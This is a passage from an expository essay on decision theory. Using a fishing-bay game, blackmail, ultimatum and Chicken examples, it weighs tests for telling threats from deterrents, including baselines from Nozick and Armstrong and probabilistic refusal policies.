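There is also reason to doubt that smart citizens would ignore punishment. The state may want to punish an offender to deter others who are watching, and that reason applies whatever the offender was thinking. A smart person who ignored the law would still go to prison. Moreover, if almost everyone benefits from preventing crime, a smarter population might be at least as good at making punishment work. This is only plausible, but it weakens the claim that deterrence would fail among smarter people.

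Taken literally, the test seems to allow this kind of punishment. A penalty is a threat if the committer would inflict it only because of its effect on the target's choice, and here the benefit comes from other people's choices. Suppose Ben has entered and two other fishers are watching. Ana loses 7 by fighting him but gains 10 if this keeps both of the others out, so she comes out 3 ahead. She would then have a reason to fight Ben even if she followed CDT, so under the literal test she is warning him rather than threatening him.

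But Ana gains from the fight only if it makes the other fishers give in. If they would enter no matter what she did to Ben, she would lose 7 and gain nothing. So whether her announcement to Ben is a threat or a warning depends on how the other fishers respond to threats. If they give in easily, Ben should stay out, even if he would have defied her with nobody watching.

Selten's chain store game poses a further problem because backward induction removes the later benefit of every fight, starting with the last, so the store's commitment would count as a threat to every competitor. Each fight can be worthwhile only if the series has no known end or the competitors are uncertain about what the store will do.

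It seems better to apply the test to all the potential targets together. Ana would not fight if fighting had no effect on what any of them did, so her policy is a threat to the group. If the test were applied to each target separately, a racketeer who burns down one shop to frighten twenty other shopkeepers into paying would be giving the first shopkeeper a warning rather than a threat. The drawback of testing the group together is that a good deal of ordinary law enforcement becomes a threat to the public. A bank that spends more on repossessing a house than the house is worth, so that other borrowers keep paying, would also be making a threat.

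The value of an audience also varies a great deal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat can show ruthlessness and make later threats more credible, and that a mafia member may gain authority this way. But the article suggests that such signals are bad for the threatener in most cases, though it presents this as far from certain. On a literal reading of the test, a beating that would be a threat in private could count as a warning if a crowd were watching.

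Others also observe how the target responds. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the strongest effect of this on the target is that giving in encourages other extorters, which may be why so many people feel that they should not give in. Successful bargaining doesn't encourage others to harm you in this way, even though the article treats extortion and bargaining over gains from trade as having equivalent payoffs in a single encounter.

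### Agents made to want the penalty

Ana's bond changed what she would lose by sharing. She could get the same result by changing what she wants. Suppose she takes a pill that makes her enjoy fighting intruders so much that a fight with Ben is worth 6 to her. She would then fight him anyway, and her warning would be sincere. If we compare this with never having taken the pill, the result depends on whether we use her new values or her old ones, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

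Defenders of the test therefore add a clause about the desire's origin. A penalty still counts as a threat if the agent wants to inflict it only because someone, such as a designer or the agent's earlier self, gave it that desire to influence targets. Before Ana took the pill, she would have preferred to share with Ben if he entered, and she took it to keep him out, so under this clause she is still threatening him.

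The same issue arises with things that have no desires. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the road should swerve, since refusing would not reduce the number of boulders. But if drivers swerve for anything that can't respond to them, someone who wants the road to themselves has a reason to become like a boulder, or at least to look like one. With the clause, a driver can swerve for natural boulders but refuse to swerve for those that someone rolled down the hill because drivers swerve.

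Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in the ultimatum game. He imagines a robot programmed to reject every offer below $9. If someone designed the robot, he thinks the proposer should offer it $9 with at most 55% probability. The robot would then get at most $4.95 on average, slightly less than the $5 it would get from an equal split. He contrasts the robot with the farmer's field of grain, which nobody designed to influence the farmer. If people gave in to simple programs, an agent that could rewrite itself would have a reason to turn itself into one.

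A company can do something similar with human employees by giving its complaints staff no authority to grant refunds, so that customers gain nothing by arguing with them. The staff can't change the policy, but the company chose to withhold that authority, and it keeps the money when customers give up. Under the clause, the company is the committer.

FDT itself gives the clause some support, because its argument for refusing blackmail requires the committer's action to depend on the target's policy. A natural boulder would have fallen whatever drivers did, but someone who sends a boulder down to clear the road might not have done so if drivers never swerved.

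FDT doesn't always support refusing to swerve for a boulder made to influence drivers, although some defenders hold that an LDT agent should always refuse, even if the maker never considered LDT agents in particular. Suppose the maker expects to meet 100 drivers, and 95 of them follow CDT and will swerve, which is enough to make the scheme worthwhile. If the other five refuse, the maker sends the boulder anyway and it hits them. Under FDT, those five should swerve, provided their refusal would not have changed the maker's decision.

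A lone taxpayer may face the same problem. Even if they regard a tax as extortion, their refusal will not change the government's policy when everyone else pays, though a large group refusing together might. So knowing why someone made a threat is not always enough to know whether refusing would have prevented it.

### Keltham and Nethys

*Planecrash* makes the clause about origins part of its plot. Keltham arrives in Golarion, a world ruled by gods, where a substantial fraction of people go to hell when they die and are tortured forever. Some of the gods could destroy the world, but they all understand decision theory, so nobody can extort concessions from them by threatening to destroy it. They will make concessions only to someone who really prefers destroying the world to leaving it as it is, and they have ways of checking whether that preference is real.

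Keltham does have this preference, because of hell, so once he can destroy the world, he can negotiate without making what the gods regard as a threat. The gods agree to shut down hell and make several other changes.

Nethys, the god of knowledge, magic and destruction, wants Keltham to succeed. But Nethys would rather keep the existing world than destroy it. If Nethys gave Keltham the power to make his demands, the other gods would treat Keltham as his pawn and refuse to negotiate. So Nethys removes an obstacle from Keltham's path only after Keltham has proved that he could have overcome it alone. Keltham would want the same thing and be equally dangerous with or without Nethys's help. The gods would respond differently only because of how Keltham got his power.

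Keltham also speculates that a distant power may have sent him to Golarion because that took fewer resources than any other way to stop something it objected to. If he is right, the clause is hard to apply. The power would have chosen Keltham for preferences he already had, rather than giving them to him, and put him where he could act on them. If the power would not have destroyed the world itself, sending him looks very much like what Nethys has to avoid.

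### How far back the clause goes

A company could make a similar choice by hiring a negotiator with a terrible temper. If it picked that person to frighten suppliers, the clause should presumably apply. But if the company promotes whoever gets the best prices, without asking how, it might end up promoting bad-tempered negotiators because suppliers give in to them, even though nobody at the company planned this.

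Human vengefulness may have a similar history. People may feel anger and want revenge because these feelings make them willing to retaliate even when doing so hurts them, which discourages others from harming them. If so, natural selection could have favoured vengeful people partly because their neighbours gave in. Suppose Ana has inherited such a temper, and it makes fighting Ben worth 6 to her. She would fight him even if she knew that fighting would not influence anyone's behaviour.

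If the clause covers only deliberate design, Ana is giving Ben a warning, and her temper is like a natural boulder. But targets' behavior affects natural selection much as it would affect a designer's choices. Where nobody gives in to vengeful people, they lose by retaliating and deter nobody, so one would expect fewer of them. Drivers' reason for refusing a designed boulder therefore seems to apply here too, even though nobody intended to make Ana vengeful.

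The clause could be widened to cover any desire that exists because targets have given in to it. Ana would then be threatening Ben. But entering the bay now can't prevent her ancestors from having become vengeful. Ben's policy could matter to whether they did only if it was closely related to the way people made such decisions in the distant past, and the connection is probably weak. Like the five drivers, he would suffer the penalty without having done much to prevent it. His own pride in defying threats might have evolved because it made other people back down, in which case the wider clause would apply to him too.

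## Second test: is the other party made worse off than a baseline?

The first test depends on what Ana wants and how she came to want it, which Ben may find hard to discover. The second test depends on what her policy does to him. Ana is threatening Ben if giving in to her would leave him worse off than some baseline, and only deterring him if it would leave him at that baseline. The hard part of applying this test is choosing the baseline.

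Philosophers who discuss this usually start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary in *Coercion*, to coerce someone into not doing something, a person must credibly announce a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it. The other person must then hold back at least partly to avoid that consequence.

These conditions don't yet separate threats from offers. A travel agent who provides holidays only to people who pay also attaches a consequence to not paying. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug can both make a person's survival depend on payment.

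Nozick separates them by comparing the consequence with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if the consequence would leave the target worse off than this baseline, and an offer if it would leave them better off. The robber is making a threat, because someone who keeps their wallet normally comes to no harm. The travel agent is making an offer, because someone who doesn't pay for a holiday normally doesn't get one.

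### What usually happens and what ought to happen

"Normal" and "expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. They usually agree, but Nozick describes a case in which they don't. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave has done. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, because the slave gains compared with what usually happens, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, in which nobody beats or owns him.

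In another of Nozick's cases, a man is drowning and a passer-by sets a condition for rescuing him. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout on Nozick's essay, explains that the passer-by is making a threat if people there routinely rescue the drowning, and an offer if they routinely let them drown. The same words, with the same two outcomes for the man, could therefore be a threat in one country and an offer in another. If the passer-by has a duty to rescue him, the proposal is a threat in both countries under the moral baseline.

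When the two baselines disagree, Nozick uses the one that the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him. This seems right for the slave, but it wouldn't settle the case of Ana and Ben. If custom gave Ana the bay and morality required her to share it, Ben could choose morality as the baseline, and her policy would be a threat. But Ana is the recipient of Ben's policy of entering regardless, so she could choose custom, and his policy would be a threat too.

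The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case, even when custom and morality agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that workers would probably prefer to be paid for nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who told them they would be fired for shirking would be making a coercive threat. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book became the standard starting point for later work, relied on the moral baseline. In his view, a threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights.

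On Wertheimer's view, we can't say whether Ana is making a threat until we settle who has a right to fish in the bay and whether that right includes fighting intruders. Critics of moral accounts, whose arguments Kiener reports, think this order is wrong. They say a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces someone just as a robber would, although the officer's demand is legitimate. They also say moral accounts are circular. If Ben wants to show that Ana is wrong to fight because she is making a threat, he can't use a definition that requires him to show first that fighting would be wrong.

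### Ana's policy under three baselines

Nozick compares the penalty with the baseline. If Ben enters and Ana fights, Ben gets −2, which is worse than he would do under any plausible division of the bay. On this comparison alone, nearly every deterrent with a painful penalty would be a threat. One could avoid that result by treating the penalty as a normal response to what the target did, as most people do when an employer fires someone for shirking. But Ana and Ben disagree about whether fighting is a normal response to his entry.

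A milder penalty would partly avoid the problem. The *Coercion* handout gives Nozick's example of a listener who says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." This isn't coercion, because a speaker who carries on ends up no worse off than one who stays quiet. Ana would do something similar if she could pull Ben's nets out of the water, so that he got 0 whether he entered or stayed out.

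Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, adds a comparison between the baseline, which he calls the default, and what the victim gets by giving in. In his model, an extorter can leave the default alone or make a threat. The victim can then surrender or resist, and if the victim resists, the extorter chooses whether to carry out the threat. Armstrong calls this extortion if four conditions hold:

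1. The victim's surrender is the extorter's best outcome.
2. Surrendering leaves the victim worse off than the default.
3. Carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than backing down, and worse off than the default.
4. Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

The third condition includes the first test's cost of carrying out the threat. The fourth distinguishes extortion from ordinary bargaining, in which each side may say it will walk away. A buyer who walks away only returns the seller to the default, so the seller is no worse off than if they had never met.

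In the bay game, the result depends on the second condition. Ben gets 0 if he gives in and stays out, so whether he is worse off depends on his baseline payoff. The table compares three baselines. The game has no outcome in which Ana is absent, so the last row assumes that the whole bay would be worth 10 to Ben, as it is to her.

| Baseline | What Ben has at the baseline | If he stays out | If he enters and Ana shares | Ana's policy of fighting |
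|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has the bay to herself | 0 | No change | He gains 5 | Deterrent |
| They share the bay | 5 | He loses 5 | No change | Threat |
| Ana isn't there at all | 10 | He loses 10 | He loses 5 | Threat |

Ana's policy, the payoffs of the game's three outcomes, and each player's prediction of what the other will do are the same in every row.

The third baseline resembles one that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in reply to Nozick. According to *Coercion* (2026), a later handout from the same course, Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt suggested a "subtraction baseline" instead. In the bay, the result depends on what is subtracted. Ben would share the bay and get 5 if only Ana's penalty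 were removed, but he would get 10 if Ana herself were removed, so even her sharing would count as a loss to him. By the same reasoning, Ana loses 5 when Ben shares with her. If each of them measured from a world without the other, their starting claims would total 20, though the bay yields only 10.

Once the parties have agreed on a baseline, though, this test can distinguish between the two policies in the mechanical blackmail case, both of which the first test classified as threats. Suppose the baseline is what both parties had before the program started. Paying would leave the agent $1,000 below the baseline, so the blackmailer is making a threat. If the blackmailer gives in to the agent's policy of refusing, she leaves the program off and loses nothing, so the agent is only deterring her. An advocate of FDT can therefore tell the agent to refuse the blackmailer and also approve of its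 commitment to refuse.

### Keeping someone out and making them leave

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, distinguished between deterring someone from acting and making them act. This distinction seems to need no judgement about what anyone is entitled to. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a LessWrong post about his 1960 book, quotes his example of two drivers. The first stops her car across the road in front of the second. She has deterred him and need do nothing more, because they will collide only if he decides to drive on. If he threatens to ram her unless she moves, the decision to collide is still his. To make her move, he would have to arrange things so that he must hit her if she stays, which Schelling calls "a degree more complicated".

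Schelling later called the second driver's kind of demand *compellence*. Someone who compels wants the target to act, and has to set a deadline because the target could otherwise always claim to be about to do it. A deterrer can wait indefinitely, because the target only has to keep from doing something.

Ana's announcement is deterrence. Ben triggers the penalty by entering, so he also decides when any confrontation happens. The mechanical blackmailer compels the agent, who must pay within 24 hours and suffers the penalty for doing nothing. Distinguishing deterrence from compulsion therefore separates the two cases without our having to decide who owns the bay or the secret.

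The distinction between deterrence and compellence is less helpful in other cases. "Scream and I'll shoot", an example from *Is that a threat?*, is deterrence, because the victim avoids the penalty by keeping quiet. A racketeer who promises to burn down a shop if it opens on Monday is also using deterrence, but a court that orders a debtor to pay by Friday is using compellence. Few people would want to refuse the court and obey the racketeer, so the distinction can't replace a baseline.

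Ben can also turn Ana's deterrence into compellence by acting early. Suppose he rows in before dawn and is already fishing when Ana first speaks to him. To have the bay to herself, she now has to make him leave. The payoffs are the same as before, with "leave" replacing "stay out" and "stay" replacing "enter", but Ben now has 5 and would lose it by doing as she asks. If the baseline is the existing state of affairs, Ana would have been deterring him the night before but is threatening him by morning.

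Strategists call Ben's move a *fait accompli* because he changes the situation before anyone can object and leaves the other side to undo it. A baseline that follows the status quo rewards this. It also raises the question of how Ana got the bay, since she might have taken it the same way a year earlier.

One commenter on the Schelling post asks why the United States didn't announce at the end of the Second World War that it would use nuclear weapons against any country that tried to develop them. Another asks what the president should then have done on learning, two years later, that Britain had an advanced nuclear programme. The first suggests threatening to bomb one site a day from a fixed date unless the British voted out their government and closed the programme. The original announcement would have been deterrence, but the ultimatum enforcing it would have been compellence.

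For updateless agents, it matters less who speaks first. Ana's policy might be to fight anyone who fishes in her bay, whether they have just arrived or have been there since dawn. If Ben predicts this before he launches his boat, he faces the same choice whether or not she has said anything. Compellence also doesn't require the complicated arrangements that Schelling described. His second driver has to make himself unable to stop, while an FDT agent could have a policy of ramming and rely on the other driver to predict it. If Ana were such an agent, her announcement the night before and her ultimatum the next morning would express the same policy, though it might be that only one of them makes Ben worse off than the baseline.

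### Whether decision theory can use a moral baseline

FDT and UDT are theories about how to pursue a goal, and they accept any utility function, which leads to an objection to the whole approach. A robber might threaten to blow up a bank unless the staff give him money, while a bank might adopt a policy of blowing up its own vault whenever someone robs it. Many people would call the robber's policy a threat and the bank's a deterrent because the robber is in the wrong. But an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat the two policies differently because of who is in the wrong.

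These theories can't supply a moral baseline, as the objection says, but a baseline can still affect an agent's calculation when other people's policies depend on it. Suppose Ben refuses any demand that would leave him with less than local custom allows, and Ana predicts this. Knowing which standard Ben applies is enough to give her a reason to respect the custom, even if she thinks it is nonsense, because a commitment that violated it would lead to a fight.

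This doesn't explain why Ben would apply that standard rather than choose one that gives him more, as the responder who held out for $9 did. To settle their dispute, a baseline would have to come from a source that neither of them controls.

### Baselines from convention

The baseline could come from what the parties already accept. *Is that a threat?* models an exchange between two people as a game whose moves and payoffs they both accept. In this model, a threat is an attempt to get the other person to accept a different game, in which a move that person wanted to make brings retaliation, while a warning gives them information about the game the two are already playing.

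In the paper's main example, Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him if he takes the last slice of pizza. This is a threat, because neither of them had accepted that taking pizza leads to a punch. If their friend Luke tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Luke is normally giving a warning, since he can't change the game between the other two. Wedge herself wouldn't be making a threat if punching whoever takes the last slice were an established convention that Biggs ought to know.

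On this account, if fishers along the coast accept that the first boat in a bay may drive off others, Ana is only reminding Ben of the rules. If they accept that the water is open to everyone, she is trying to change the rules. This baseline doesn't depend on whether the convention is just, so an agent with any utility function could use it. For the same reason, it has the defect that the slave case revealed in the statistical baseline. A person who follows a well-established cruel practice doesn't count as making a threat.

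People can also disagree about what they have accepted. The paper's example is a sign that says "Trespassers will be shot", which is very close to Ana's announcement. Opinions in an informal poll were mixed about whether the sign was a threat or a warning.

Agents that predict each other raise a further problem. Suppose Ana settled on her policy years ago, and Ben took it into account before he bought his boat. If he already expects her to fight anyone who enters, telling him doesn't change the game. But the same would be true of a blackmailer whose victim had predicted the blackmail. The paper allows that Wedge might be making a threat even if she had made up her mind long before, but she is still telling Biggs something he hadn't accepted.

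Armstrong also thinks defaults often come from norms, stated and unstated, and that this is why people find extortion so hard to identify in practice. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union thought the default was that countries could put missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Once the American blockade was in place and Soviet ships were approaching, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and practically no demand could count as extortion compared with that.

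The same thing happens on a small scale when the penalty is the baseline. If Ben stays out of the bay, he gains 2 and Ana gains 12 compared with a fight there. On that baseline, Ana has offered him a trade, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* equates extortion with bargaining in this sense.

Negotiators therefore have good reason to argue about the default. In one of Armstrong's examples, managers want to cut pay. The union says the company has always paid decently, while the managers say it has always been profitable and its industry is now in decline. If they settle halfway, it isn't clear whether that becomes the default for the next round. Another negotiator says he would happily accept the terms, but may not be able to control his army once it arrives. He presents the attack as the default and himself as trying to prevent it.

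Armstrong suggests that having a settled default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their behaviour once they know what it is. If Ben had always known that the bay was Ana's, he might have learned to fish somewhere else. But this works only if there is already a convention or someone with the authority to set one. A settled default also doesn't make the outcome fair. Armstrong points out that people can extort fair treatment from someone, and that many boycotts during the civil rights movement would count as extortion under some defaults.

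### What Ana and Ben could work out from the game alone

Without a shared convention, the parties could ask what would have happened if nobody had been able to communicate. The *Coercion* handout discusses an employer who wants to stay in business but commits to closing if the workers vote for a union. If the workers had never heard of this commitment, they could have voted for the union and kept their jobs, so the employer is making a threat. An employer who would rather close than deal with a union is only giving a warning, as under the first test. The handout treats the second case as disputed if the employer speaks up to influence the vote, but the motive for speaking makes no difference under a no-communication baseline.

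Because Ana and Ben can predict each other without speaking, they would have to imagine a baseline without the commitments themselves. The result depends on whose commitment they remove. Without Ana's, Ben enters, she shares, and they get 5 each, so her policy of fighting leaves him 5 worse off. If they instead remove Ben's policy of entering regardless and leave Ana free to commit, she commits, he stays out, and she gets 10 while he gets 0, so his policy leaves her 5 worse off.

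They could avoid this by removing both commitments. Backward induction then gives a single baseline of 5 each, which both could calculate from the payoffs and the order of moves. Against that baseline, Ana's policy would be a threat and Ben's would not. Ana might object that this is how two CDT agents would play, and she doesn't accept CDT. Ben could answer that she can use CDT to set the baseline without using it to decide how to act.

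Ana's better objection is that someone must first decide which steps count as commitments. If Ben can't turn his boat around once he is in the bay, entering is itself a commitment. In the mechanical blackmail case, this decision determines whether the blackmail is a threat. If starting the program is an ordinary move, backward induction predicts that the blackmailer will start it and the agent will pay. The baseline then already includes the agent's $1,000 loss, so paying leaves the agent no worse off and the blackmail isn't a threat. If starting the program is a commitment, the baseline excludes it. The blackmailer would then have to publish the information herself at a cost of $1,000,000, so she wouldn't do it and the agent would keep the $1,000. Paying leaves the agent worse off than that, so the blackmail is a threat.

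The baseline could instead be the most that each party can guarantee itself, whatever the other does. Ana can guarantee herself 5, since she can always share. Ben can guarantee himself only 0, by staying out. Neither policy leaves the other party below this level if that party gives in, so neither would be a threat. But this baseline is too lenient, because the mechanical blackmailer's policy wouldn't be a threat either. She can start the program whatever the agent does, so the best the agent can guarantee is a loss of $1,000, which is what she demands.

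The baselines in the earlier table all depend on facts that the payoffs leave out, such as who was using the bay first, what people there accept, or what Ben could have caught alone. Ana and Ben might know all these facts and still disagree about which one matters. Both can see from the payoffs that their guaranteed amounts add up to 5 and that the bay is worth 10 to them in total whenever they avoid a fight, so their dispute is over who should get the other 5.

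## Third test: does the policy claim more than a fair share?

Under the third test, a penalty commitment is a threat if the committer would get more than a fair share when the target gives in. It is a deterrent if it only stops the target from taking more than a fair share. A responder in the ultimatum game who turns down anything below $5 is deterring unfair offers, while one who turns down anything below $9 is making a threat. The first test can't distinguish these two responders, because both give up money only to influence the proposer.

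An agent's *fair point* is the division it regards as fair and wants its policy to protect. Suppose Ana's fair point is (10, 0), with her payoff written first, and Ben's is (5, 5). Ana's commitment to fight would bring her 10, so it is a deterrent by her fair point and a threat by his.

L Rudolf L objects that someone else might read a deterrence commitment as a threat. Some defenders of LDT have replied that this disagreement about labels doesn't matter, because refusing a threat only means making sure that the other party can't expect to gain by going beyond the fair point. Ana can do this by her standard and Ben by his, without agreeing on who is threatening whom. But if both refused every time, they would always end up fighting, so the reply depends on finding a milder way to refuse.

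### Bargains that are worse for both sides

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts with two programs that can read each other's source code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each round, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, they get (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always defect.

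Suppose the second program will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that the first cooperates in all four. The first program would score 9, which is 1 more than it would get from mutual defection, and the second would score 14. But if the first program accepts, every other program that reads its code will offer it the same deal. Yudkowsky thinks it should obviously refuse.

The first program's choice is harder if the second sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair and (12, 12) is not. If both insist, they end up with (8, 8). Yudkowsky suggests that they could settle for something like (10, 11). The second program then gets less than the 12 it would have had under the equal division, so it gains nothing by claiming a different idea of fairness. The first gets less than the 11 that the second considers fair for it, so the second can also accept without rewarding what it sees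 as greed.

The general principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than at one's own fair point. An agent could prepare a list of such bargains, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), and stop cooperating if the other side rejects them all. If the other agent makes a similar list from its own fair point, the two lists will often have a bargain in common. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later attempt to formalise the idea, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

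An agent using this principle has to consider everything the other side could do afterwards. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller tries to discourage a buyer from demanding a low price for paperclips by selling only half as many at that price. This achieves nothing if the buyer can go next door and buy the other half on the same terms.

### Refusing some of the time

In the bay case, no bargain like (10, 11) is available because Ben is either in the bay or out of it, but a lottery can take the place of one. In *Planecrash*, children learn to accept unfair offers in the ultimatum game with some probability, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates their rule for a $10 pot. If the fair offer is $5 and the proposer offers $4, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who would keep $6, then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an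 equal split.

The same reasoning works for other demands. Let G be what the other party gets if the agent gives in, F what they would get at the agent's fair point, and R what they get if the agent refuses. If the agent refuses with probability r, the other party expects (1 − r)G + rR. This is less than F when

r > (G − F) / (G − R)

The numerator is the excess the other party demands, and the denominator is what that party loses if the agent refuses. So the agent refuses just often enough that the other party's average loss from refusals is greater than the excess.

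| Demand | Excess | Cost of a refusal to the party making the demand | Refuse with probability just over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 of the $10, when $5 is fair | $1 | $6 | 1/6, or 17% |
| $9 of the $10, when $5 is fair | $4 | $9 | 4/9, or 44% |
| Going straight in Chicken | 3 | 105 | 1/35, or 3% |
| $1,000 in mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | 1/1,001, or 0.1% |

The second row explains Yudkowsky's 55% limit for the designed robot, since the same limit applies to a proposer and to a responder.

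In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Suppose the fair point is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve with 97% probability. The committed driver then expects 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss. The driver who usually swerves loses about 4 points on average, whereas one who never swerved would lose 100. A driver who always swerved would lose only 1 point, but would give everyone else a reason to commit to going straight.

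In mechanical blackmail, the agent can use a lottery to pay with a probability just under 99.9%. The blackmailer then expects to lose slightly by starting her program, so she leaves it off. If the agent receives the letter by mistake, it loses about $2,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 it would lose by refusing. At the error rate that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, this policy costs the agent less than $2 on average, while always refusing costs $900. An FDT agent that can use lotteries should therefore prefer this policy, provided the blackmailer can predict the exact probability. This condition is demanding, because she would start the program if she thought the agent would pay 99.95% of the time.

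The agent can pay this often only because carrying out the threat would cost the blackmailer a million dollars. If exposing the victim in Schwarz's $1 example would cost the blackmailer nothing, a refusal would cost the blackmailer only the $1. That is also the excess, so the formula requires the victim to refuse every time. The lottery therefore doesn't answer Schwarz's objection when threats cost little to carry out. The lottery also requires the agent to know something about the other party's payoffs. Defenders of the rule advise an agent that knows nothing about those payoffs to refuse outright.

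If the other party would get more by inflicting the penalty than at the fair point, the formula gives a probability above 1, so even refusing every time wouldn't make the demand unprofitable. For instance, if fighting were worth 6 to Ana, Ben couldn't hold her to 5 by entering more often.

The rule also applies when the other party commits first. If a proposer announces an irrevocable decision to offer $4, the responder should still accept with a probability just under 5/6, because always accepting after such an announcement would give proposers a reason to make one. Some defenders would go further and treat a stone with "Threat" written on it the same way, regardless of how it got there. This would avoid the first test's problem of tracing where a desire came from, but the agent would sometimes refuse to swerve for natural boulders too.

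### How steeply to refuse

The proposer should do worse the less they offer, but an agent that refuses more often than necessary destroys money for no reason. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky suggests that a responder who regards $5 as fair could accept a smaller offer q with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The exponent makes the proposer's expected payoff fall slowly as the offer shrinks. With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would expect $5 whatever they offered and would have no reason to be fair. The table compares the formula with acceptance rates from an experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

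| Offer | Accepted under the formula | Proposer expects | Accepted by people | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People accept offers of $4 about as often as the formula recommends, but they reject lower offers far more often than it does. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense where some responders are pushovers. Suppose most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, and pushovers accept it with 90% probability, which earns $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a pushover, a proposer who can't tell them apart earns more by offering everyone $3 than the $5 from an even split. The other responders would have to reject $3 more often to make it unprofitable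 again. How sharply a responder's acceptance rate should fall as offers get lower therefore depends on who else the proposer might meet.

A responder could also choose a curve that favours itself. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder who can publish a curve shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. Another calculated that the proposer would then do best by offering two thirds of the $10, which the responder would accept only 44% of the time, getting $2.96 on average. A better-designed curve could get a greedy responder more, but a proposer following the same rule would answer it with a lottery of their own.

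*Probabilistic Negotiation* also describes an attempt to use the idea at work. Before the annual review, an employee of a financial technology company told their boss how likely they were to stay, depending on their rating. The probability was 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The employee ran a risk analytics team, so their boss was used to thinking in probabilities. One commenter warned that in most other workplaces the boss would probably see this as a nasty game and stop trusting the employee.

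The children in *Planecrash* don't have this problem. They all know the rule, so when someone rolls a die and rejects an offer, nobody takes it as a punishment. They also know that an unfair offer may be an honest mistake, since one of them may have worked harder than the other realised.

### Two fair points in one bay

Suppose both Ana and Ben follow the rule, each knows the other's policy, and they still disagree about what is fair.

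Ana's fair point is (10, 0), so she wants Ben to expect no more than 0 if he enters. If she shares with probability s, he expects 5s − 2(1 − s), which is below 0 when s is below 2/7. She therefore shares with a probability just under 2/7 and otherwise fights.

Ben's fair point is (5, 5), so he wants Ana's expected payoff to be no more than 5. If he stays out, she gets 10. If he enters, she gets 5 with probability 2/7 and −2 with probability 5/7, which averages 0. He therefore stays out with a probability just under 1/2 and otherwise enters.

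Ana now expects about 5 and Ben about 0. They fight when Ben enters and Ana doesn't share, which happens with probability 1/2 × 5/7, or about 36%. A fight leaves them with a total of −4 instead of 10, so on average they together lose 5 of the possible 10.

This is much better for both of them than a guaranteed fight. It is also better for Ben than using a lottery alone. If Ana always fought, Ben could stay out with probability just under 7/12, which would hold her expected payoff to 5. They would then fight about 42% of the time, and Ben would expect −0.83. When Ana softens her policy, she still expects 5, so Ben gets all of the benefit.

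The table shows what happens for each combination of fair points.

| Ana's fair point | Ben's fair point | What happens | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | Ben enters and Ana shares | 5 | 5 |
| (5, 5) | (10, 0) | Ben stays out, though Ana would have shared | 10 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 0) | Ben stays out | 10 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | (5, 5) | Both use lotteries | About 5 | About 0 |

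Ana can't gain by exaggerating, because whatever her own fair point is, she expects 5 if Ben's is (5, 5) and 10 if it is (10, 0). Ben can't gain by giving way, because he expects 0 when Ana's fair point is (10, 0) and would lose 5 by conceding the bay if she were willing to share. So the rule doesn't reward either of them for pretending to have a more demanding idea of fairness. But they still lose value when they honestly disagree, and they lose it again each time they meet until they settle the disagreement.

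In the last row, each party gets what the other thinks is fair for them, so Ana gets 5 and Ben gets 0. Stuart Armstrong proposed this as a general solution in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2013 post, leaving out the small extra penalty that Yudkowsky adds for going beyond the fair point. Armstrong's version wastes slightly less, but it gives Ana no reason to moderate her claim. She gets 5 either way, so if she disliked Ben even slightly, she would claim the whole bay to leave him with nothing. One commenter called agents who break ties in this way "pirates" and argued that even a tiny penalty would deter them.

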